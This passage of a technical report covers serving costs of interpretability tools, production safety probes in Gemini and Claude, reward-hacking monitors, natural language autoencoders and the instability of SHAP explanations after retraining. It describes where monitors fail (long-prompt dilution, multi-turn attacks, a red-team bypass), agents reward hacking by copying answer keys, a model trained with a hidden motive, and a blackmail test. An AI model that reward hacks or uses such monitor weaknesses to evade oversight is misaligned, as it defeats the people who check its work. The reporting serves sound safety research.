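For long conversations, the memory that SAEs occupy can slow serving more than their computation does. Blum and colleagues measured the two effects separately by running five SAEs on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using long prompts and answers of about 6,000 tokens each. The SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. When the researchers disabled the SAE kernels but left the memory occupied, the engine completed requests 12% faster. Returning the memory to the KV cache added another 20%, as the number of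 requests in progress rose from about 35 to 50.

Returning the memory is complicated because the recorded graph contains fixed addresses. ORIGAMI reserves more addresses for the KV cache than it has memory for. When an operator switches an SAE off, the system copies the SAE's contents to CPU memory and attaches the freed GPU memory to the spare addresses. To switch the SAE on again, the system has to take that memory back by interrupting some requests. It starts with the newest because they have the least work to repeat. In the test, it interrupted 15 requests, while a simpler method interrupted all of them.

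A company that needs only a few known features can avoid most of these costs. In many SAEs, the strength of feature $i$ depends only on that feature's own weights, for example

$$f_i(a)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot a+c_i).$$

The tool can then store and compute only the features it uses. In the example above, 15 features need about 0.12 megabytes, compared with 537 for the whole encoder. Zhang and colleagues did this on the GPU for 15 of the 262,144 features in an SAE for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Their system kept at least 96% of vLLM's throughput. When they computed the features on the CPU instead, which made the GPU wait for each value, the system kept only 17% with 128 requests in progress.

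Computing only selected features does not work for TopK SAEs, which keep only the few strongest features and so have to compute all of them first. It also misses any feature that nobody thought to select, and finding such features is one of the reasons to use an SAE instead of a probe.

### Copying activations out of the GPU

ORIGAMI and the system by Zhang and colleagues analyse activations on the GPU and send out only small results, such as a probe score. Other tools copy the activations to the CPU for later analysis. Copying lets a team decide afterwards what to look for, but it moves much more data.

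vLLM Hook, an open-source plugin from IBM, can save activations or steer the model. As Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe, the developer lists the parts of the model to read in a configuration file. Their example, a detector of malicious instructions for IBM's Granite 8B model, names 41 attention heads. The plugin saves the query and key vectors from which these heads compute their scores, and an analysis program then works out the scores again. Unlike FlashInspect, this leaves the attention kernel alone, but it repeats part of the calculation. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's documentation, vLLM's own extraction feature needs an extra draft model in memory, which leaves less room for the KV cache.

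The plugin's first version was too slow for a busy service. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, used it to copy activations from every layer of three models. At just one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152–252 milliseconds, compared with 12–34 for vLLM alone, and the delay between later tokens was five to eight times as long. Each hook made the model wait for a copy to finish, and the hooks prevented vLLM from replaying its CUDA graphs. Version 1, from November 2026, records its capture steps in the graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small but give no measurements, and neither the old figures nor ORIGAMI's measure the new version's overhead.

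Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and moves them to the CPU in the background. It slowed live serving by about 6% on average under moderate load. The approach works only while the connection between the GPU and the CPU can keep up. In a stress test that captured data at 325 points in the model, including full tables of attention scores, the buffer filled up and the run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. When the system did not capture data for some requests, the overhead fell from 692% to 56%. A company that wants to save everything may therefore have to accept either slower answers or incomplete records.

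### Models split over several GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix, and the GPUs combine their partial results at fixed points in each layer. Between those points, a hook on one GPU captures only part of the layer's activations. If the MLP computes 16,384 numbers and the engine divides them among four GPUs, each holds 4,096. After the GPUs combine their results, each has the complete residual stream, so a tool can read it from any of them.

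Goodfire used this shortcut on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, split over the eight GPUs of one machine. Its modified version of SGLang collected activations at 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could process three billion tokens in about six hours. The engineers ran texts prepared in advance and needed only the prefill stage, so they left out support for CUDA graphs. This is good evidence that researchers can gather training data for an SAE at this scale, but it does not measure the overhead of monitoring a model while it generates text.

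*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin published by the UK AI Security Institute, also reads the residual stream from one GPU and supports models spread over several machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes. In a test on a single GPU, vLLM ran about 20% slower with the plugin than without it. The plugin reads and changes only the residual stream, so a tool that needs attention scores would have to add its own hooks.

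In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) split models of up to 70 billion parameters over four GPUs and applied the logit lens, which translates each layer's activations into the tokens the model would predict from them. They saved the activations while the model was writing and translated them only afterwards. Saving one kind of activation for 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, and they saved three kinds.

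For a 500-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B, the method took 20 seconds, while rerunning the model for each layer took 833. This 41-fold speed-up is over a very inefficient baseline, and it doesn't show how much the recording slows the model. ORIGAMI and vLLM Hook work in the shared batches of a live service, but this system handles one conversation at a time, so it suits a researcher studying a large model better than a company monitoring one.

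### What still depends on manual work

Blum and colleagues had to place ORIGAMI's hooks by hand for each new model architecture. The compiler has to match an instruction such as "after the MLP in layer 12" to a line of the model's code, and model families organise their code differently. The researchers found placing the hooks fairly straightforward, but a company switching to a new architecture has to redo them before it can test whether its old probes still work.

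An engine upgrade can cause similar trouble even when the model has not changed. vLLM executes the model through a component called the model runner. The system by Zhang and colleagues requires the V1 runner, while version 1 of vLLM Hook requires the V2 runner, so a team could not simply run both in the same service. To reduce the risk of silent failure, Zhang and colleagues' system runs a check at start-up that stops the engine from launching in an unsupported configuration. It also records a step number with each captured activation. If the number is out of date, the capture did not run, and the system refuses the request.

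Their system works only when the whole model fits on one GPU, and it does not support speculative decoding, a common technique in which a faster method drafts several tokens for the main model to check. It also holds back each answer until the model has finished writing, so that it can still replace the answer with a refusal. Users who are used to seeing text appear word by word would notice this wait, which the throughput figures do not include.

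ORIGAMI does not strictly separate the memory of different tools, so a faulty tool could corrupt another's data. It also does not check that custom kernels are safe to record in a graph, and it cannot apply different tools to requests that share a cached prefix. Even a tool that only reads activations can have side effects, because engines often merge neighbouring operations into one kernel and must run them separately if the tool reads a value between them. This is slower and, as Yu and colleagues found at a few capture points, can change the rounding enough to alter the model's output slightly.

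## Which interpretability tools do companies run in live AI services?

Google and Anthropic run interpretability tools in public AI services. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic pairs a probe with a separate classifier to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Most published figures come from test datasets and trial runs, so the accuracy of these tools in daily use is less certain.

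### How a probe scores a prompt in Gemini

Checking every prompt for harmful requests with a second, equally capable language model could double a company's costs. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's researchers built such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with hacking are hard to pick out because students and security staff have good reasons to ask similar questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax worked.

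The simplest probe takes the activation $a_j$ of each token at a middle layer, scores it with a learned direction $w$, and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$s=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot a_j.$$

The probe flags the prompt if $s$ is above a threshold. Averaging works fairly well for short prompts, but in long prompts it dilutes the scores of a harmful passage. Suppose a harmful request has 40 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and both the offset $b$ and the threshold are 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (40 × 5 − 60)/100 = 1.4, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is (40 × 5 − 99,960)/100,000, or about −1, so the probe misses the same request.

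Kramár and colleagues measured this effect by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

An attention probe reduces the problem by learning which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still add up to a fixed total. If a harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it gets half the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.1% in a million-token prompt. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

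The researchers' MultiMax probe uses the highest score instead of an average. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$. It then compares these vectors with several learned directions $v_1,\dots,v_H$ and adds up the best match for each:

$$s=b+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

With a single direction and the example's token scores, the maximum is 5 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks.

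The drawback is that every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a 500-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. In the tests, MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

For their further experiments, the researchers chose a compromise that takes the highest weighted average from any window of ten neighbouring tokens. A single stray token usually has less influence this way, but a harmful passage can still fill a window. The table compares the main designs. The overall error also includes other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

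| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe with average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (chosen) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
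| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The chosen probe performed nearly as well as Flash at less than 1/10,000 of the cost. A variant of it had an error of 2.50% in the main results, higher than Flash's 2.04% and the 2.21% of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperformed every language model they tried. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14% for Flash.

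### Why training on long prompts is expensive

An ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data include them, but in these experiments including them made training 22 times as expensive. The main obstacle is memory. If each token's activation is 4,096 two-byte numbers, a 1,000-token prompt takes up 8.2 megabytes at one layer and a million-token prompt takes up 8.2 gigabytes. Five hundred prompts of that length would need about 4 terabytes.

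With short prompts, the researchers could load all the activations into the chips' memory once and go through them 1,000 times. The activations from long prompts did not fit, so the software had to keep moving data in and out during training.

The higher compute requirement would also have limited the search for better designs. The researchers tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best design also relied on maximum scores and had an error of 2.53%, although AlphaEvolve had trained the probes only on short prompts. Training that takes little compute is also useful after launch, because a team may need a new probe when it updates the model.

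### Sending only uncertain cases to a language model

Few probes are accurate enough to block answers without a second check. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to find conversations that could lead to serious harm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. A service that used either one to block answers would wrongly do so in 10,000 of every million low-stakes conversations.

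A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues therefore sent the cases where the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. This cascade outperformed either method alone for the same amount of computing, partly because the two made different mistakes. The researchers tested it on existing datasets, not in a live service.

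The Gemini researchers used two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those that score above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to a language model for a decision. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring −4 would pass, one scoring 5 would be flagged, and one scoring 1 would go to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost.

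The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so this is roughly the cost of sending one prompt in 50 to Flash. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and it rose when more did. The error bars for most settings overlapped, so the evidence is much stronger for the savings than for better accuracy.

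Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed that deployment. The error rates and the savings from the cascade come from test data, so readers cannot tell from them which design or thresholds the live service uses, or whether it uses a cascade.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's system checks Claude's answers as well as users' prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from every layer and updates its score after each token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The probe screens for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

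Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation. If a conversation starts with harmless chemistry and becomes harmful near the end, ordinary training pushes the probe to give the harmless opening a high score too. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each position $t$ a weight that depends on the probe's own score $z_t$:

$$\omega_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

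With two positions that score −2 and 3, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening low, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the highest score, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token would not trigger the probe. The working version uses a running average, which needs only one stored number per conversation.

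By the researchers' estimate, a probe on 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe can therefore check everything, and conversations that score above a threshold go to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score combines the two:

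$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe scores 2 and the classifier scores −3, the combined score is −0.25. A low classifier score can therefore cancel out a moderate alarm from the probe, but a strong one still affects the result. In tests on saved conversations, combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, whose errors were more alike.

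Cunningham and colleagues describe the system as guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their traffic figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real requests without controlling the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier for a closer check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be below 0.05%.

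An earlier Anthropic system without probes refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computing costs by 23%. The new system needed about 1/40 of the computation of a single classifier that reads every conversation. It was also harder to bypass, and people found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. These attempts were part of an organised test, so they do not measure how often the system misses harmful requests from ordinary users.

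The probe may need retraining when Claude is updated because it reads Sonnet 4.5's activations. The classifier reads text, so it could check a new Claude version without changes.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Companies may also want to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking rates of 50–96% for three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three tests of AI agents. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a memorized solution, so a narrower definition would probably give lower rates.

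Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour, subtracting one average activation from another. The researchers then looked for internet texts that produced a strong signal in that direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure, not just a pattern in the code examples.

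According to Goodfire, the resulting probes caught cases missed by language models that read the agents' written reasoning. The company proposes using them to pause training runs and to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. These are research results and proposed uses, whereas the Gemini and Claude probes are part of existing services.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary words, so unlike a probe, it can bring up something that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild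 the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\|h-R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less to work with and the error rises.

In training, both copies first learn the format from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

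This training doesn't directly reward true statements. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text on Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Staff can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no equally direct way to check claims about the model's unstated reasoning.

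Anthropic first used NLAs to examine models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an AI agent had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

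NLAs also take far more compute to run than probes. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Describing only 50 activations would reduce this to 25,000 tokens but could miss the important ones. This happened in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, where signs that Claude recognized the test appeared less often in the sampled descriptions than in its written answers.

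Both parts of an NLA start as copies of one model and learn from its activations, so the tool is specific to that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, although they did not study it carefully. Training an NLA for a new model can take a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

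In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic wants such monitors partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Longer training alone may not fix this, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout the NLA training they measured.

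## Why do explanations change when a model is retrained?

Retraining can change the explanations of even a simple model while barely changing its predictions. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's income from payslips, $x_1$, and from bank deposits, $x_2$. Both numbers are relative to the average applicant and are almost always close. The current model computes $2x_1$, and the retrained model computes $2x_2$. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so retraining moves the entire attribution from payslips to deposits. The table shows the result for an applicant with $x_1=1.5$ and $x_2=1.4$, along with two other models that fit about as well.

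| Weights | Score | SHAP value, payslips | SHAP value, deposits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (2, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (1, 1) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| (3, −1) | 3.1 | 4.5 | −1.4 |

Any two weights that add up to 2 give similar scores, as long as neither is extreme. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the scores of the first two models typically differ by about 0.28 points, while applicants' scores typically vary by 2 points. All four models belong to the same Rashomon set. They fit the data almost equally well, so a few new records or a different random seed can determine which one the lender gets.

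### Why one ranking cannot fit every version

Caraker and colleagues prove that this conflict has no perfect solution. Their theorem is about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
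- It is stable if it stays the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose that feature $j$ is more important than feature $k$ in model $f$, but $k$ is more important than $j$ in model $f'$. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ above $j$, so no ranking can have all three properties.

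The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they exist whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and some model relies on one more than the other. Swapping that model's two inputs gives a second model with the same expected error and the opposite order of importance, as when the weights (2, 0) become (0, 2). The researchers checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean also revealed two contradictions in the assumptions they had first used for their more detailed results.

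A company therefore has to give up one of the properties. It gives up stability if it computes a new ranking after each update, and faithfulness if it keeps the old one. It can also report the two features as tied, and averaging attributions over many models tends to produce such ties. The conflict arises only when one ranking has to cover several models, so a company that never updates its model does not face it.

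### How often features swap places

The theorem shows that swaps can happen, but not how often they do. That depends on the average gap between two features' importances, $\mu$, and on how much the gap varies from one retrained model to the next, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

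where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no gap, the order is a coin flip. With a gap of one standard deviation, 16% of models reverse it, and with two, about 2% do.

This is why features with clearly different effects stay in order even when they are highly correlated. Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. Where the gap was between half and one standard deviation, the formula predicted reversals in 22.7% of models, and the observed rate was 22.9%. All 228 pairs with a gap above 1.96 standard deviations had reversal rates below 5%. The formula overestimated reversals for nearly tied features, predicting a rate of 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

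In a breast cancer dataset, for example, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance (0.940 and 0.901). Their order by importance changed in 48% of comparisons. Average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order changed in only 2%. In simulated data where one feature clearly had the larger effect, the order never changed, even at a correlation of 0.95.

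The type of model matters too. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each corrects the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to split on the payslips, it removes much of the signal that the deposits share, so later trees use the deposits less. In an idealized model where the two features have correlation $\rho$, the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, or 5.3 times as many when $\rho=0.9$. In tests with XGBoost, a popular boosting library, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so the two features should end up with similar shares of the splits.

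Gradient boosting can still be as stable as a random forest in practice. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important features across repeated training runs, measuring the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a basic neural network. On average, two runs of the neural network shared fewer than three of their top five features. Switching to another type of model also changed the list, with an average overlap of 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points.

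New data can cause swaps even when the random seed stays the same. When XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, the same data always produce the same model. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained 50 models on different 80% samples of one dataset. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when they kept the data fixed and let XGBoost sample rows at random.

Rankings can also make small numerical changes look large. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on unchanged credit models, changes in the SHAP values almost never exceeded a random baseline, but changes in the top-three feature lists exceeded it in 10–65% of comparisons. For one model, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons.

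### A survey of public datasets

To find out how common these swaps are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

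A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that most explanations change. The researchers consider it a lower bound because a sample of 20 models often misses a pair that reverses only slightly more than 10% of the time. But chance can also raise the figure. A pair that reverses in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold in such a sample. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would cross it would be 79%. This may explain part of the very high rate among datasets with many features.

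Imbalanced outcomes and missing values, both common in business data, make the problem worse. In a synthetic dataset with 20 correlated pairs, 7 pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, but all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a similar dataset, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. Fraud is rare and credit files often have gaps, so lenders may see more swaps than tests on clean, balanced data suggest.

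Caraker and colleagues also retrained a model 50 times on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, adding 5% noise each round. The rank correlation with the original feature ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, fell from 1.0 to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50.

The researchers attribute the recovery to the noise levelling off, but that would better explain a plateau than a rise. If the order of similar features is partly random in each round, the correlation would go up and down anyway. The experiment shows that small changes can add up until little of the original order is left, but it is a poor guide to how fast this happens in a real system, where data do not normally get noisier with each update.

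### Changes caused by retuning

Explanations can change even when no features are correlated. Teams often adjust a model's settings when they retrain it, and Bensmail (2026) tested the effect of this in *EvoXplain*. Bensmail trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, 1,000 times on each of ten random splits of the breast cancer data, varying the strength of regularization, the penalty that keeps weights small. The resulting SHAP importances were then grouped by similarity.

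The explanations formed two groups on every split, although average accuracy was always between 95.6% and 97.6%. One group put more weight on the size of the cell nuclei, and the other on their shape and variability. Two groups also appeared on every split of COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. When Bensmail fixed the regularization strength, each dataset had only one group. When the strength varied on synthetic data with uncorrelated features, the explanations again spread out into distinct regions.

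Bensmail argues that the two groups do not simply correspond to weak and strong regularization, because each contains settings from the whole range. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. Training has no randomness, so on a given split the setting fully determines the model and its SHAP values. The groups must therefore depend on the setting in some way, and the 1,000 runs measure the effect of retuning rather than of retraining alone. Random forests, which do train randomly, also formed two groups on the breast cancer data, but the experiment varied their settings too.

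The choice of model sometimes changed the predictions for individual patients. Bensmail compared a typical model from each group on one split, where both were about 95% accurate. For one patient with a malignant tumour, the first model gave a 72% probability of cancer and the second gave 4%. A company that checks only overall accuracy after an update would miss both the new explanation and the new decision.

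### What limits the change

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) worked out how far a neural network's explanations can change when its training data change (*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*). In their theory, an explanation is the gradient $\nabla_x f(x;\theta)$, the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature, where $\theta$ are the model's weights.

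The first step limits how far the weights can move, from $\theta_1$ before the update to $\theta_2$ after it:

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C.$$

Here $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the distance between the old and new data, computed by pairing each old record with a new one so that the pairs are as close as possible. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the old model responds to a change in its inputs. The strength of weight decay is $\gamma$, which sets a penalty of $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ that pulls the weights towards zero during training. $C$ is small if both models fit their own data about equally well.

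The bound follows from comparing two changes in the loss, the error that training minimizes. When the data shift, the old model's loss rises by at most $L\,d(D_1,D_2)$. Because of weight decay, the loss curves upwards around the new best model, so weights at distance $r$ from it have a loss at least $\gamma r^2$ higher. The old weights can therefore be no further from the new ones than the distance $r$ at which $\gamma r^2=L\,d(D_1,D_2)$, apart from the correction $C$.

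The second step turns this into a limit on the average change in explanations:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)\|\le K\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|.$$

$K$ measures how sensitive the gradients are to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that the upper limit of $K$ grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies. Explanations can therefore change more when the data shift further or the model curves more sharply, and less when weight decay is stronger. If $K$ and $L$ stay the same, quadrupling the data shift doubles the main term of the limit on how much explanations can change, while quadrupling the weight decay halves it.

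Weight decay helps with the lender's two income features because it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2), 10 for (3, −1), and 2 for (1, 1). Training therefore favours the model that uses both features equally, and retraining is likely to arrive near the same model again. The theory goes further and assumes that each dataset has a single best model, so it does not cover the hardest case, in which retraining can end at any of several equally good models.

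Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on World Health Organization data about life expectancy. They trained a network on records from before 2012, then trained a new one from scratch on the full dataset. The table shows the effect of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Average change in gradients | Top SHAP features that stayed on the list with the same sign | Accuracy after retraining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
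| 0 | 0.295 | 52% | 93.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.150 | 56% | 93.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 67% | 92.5% |

The change in gradients fell by a factor of almost 100, but the lists of top features became only moderately more stable. Strong weight decay makes the gradients smaller, so the difference between them shrinks even if the features keep changing order. The third column matters more for a company that reports the top reasons for a decision.

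With weight decay at 0.001, replacing the common ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one also reduced the change in gradients, from 0.150 to 0.076. Fine-tuning the old network instead of starting from scratch more than halved the movement of the weights, from 3.50 to 1.53, but reduced the change in gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122.

The inequalities show which choices should help, but they are too loose to predict the size of a change. They also do not apply to tree models, for which the experiments gave mixed results. With XGBoost, stronger regularization made SHAP explanations more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME.

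### Old explanations in fraud detection

Ozechi's fraud study tests how much accuracy a company loses if it keeps using an old model's explanations after retraining. Ozechi trained a detector on the first 354,324 transactions in a public dataset and divided the later ones into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, 54–70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. The relation between the features and fraud did not detectably change, so this was data drift without measurable concept drift.

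The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each transaction is alone. Unusual transactions need fewer splits. The explanation method, ExIFFI, gives a feature a higher score when a split on it separates the transaction from more of the others. For example, a split that leaves the transaction in a group of 10 out of 1,000 records gives the feature 1,000/10 = 100 points, while a split that leaves it in a group of 500 gives 2.

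Ozechi then retrained the detector for each window on all the data up to that point. The table shows how much the retrained detector's score changed when typical values replaced those of the five features that each explanation ranked highest.

| Window | Features that drifted | Score change, fresh explanation | Score change, old explanation | Old as a share of fresh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 53.7% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 75% |
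| 2 | 70.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 77% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The gap between old and fresh explanations did not grow with time or the amount of drift. Ozechi describes it as a fixed penalty for using an older explanation.

The gap may come from replacing one isolation forest with another rather than from drift. It was already there in the first window, and even two isolation forests trained on the same data would differ somewhat. The study does not compare two such forests, so it cannot separate the two causes. The retrained detectors also shared at least 60% of their training data with the original. The explanations of a detector trained only on recent transactions might have differed more from the old ones.

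The scores changed by only a few percent because the detector relied on many features. The top five features received about 18% of the original detector's total attribution, so the test covers a small part of each explanation.

Explanations also lost fidelity without any update. When Ozechi left the original detector unchanged, the effect of its top five features on its score fell by 9% between the first and last windows. The order of its features stayed fairly steady, with rank correlations of 0.81–0.83 between neighbouring windows, so checking only the order could have missed the decline. Ozechi concludes that companies should monitor fidelity separately from detection performance. Ordinary monitoring would also have shown a problem in this case, though, since the detector's F1 score, which combines missed fraud and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

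### A power plant where the order held

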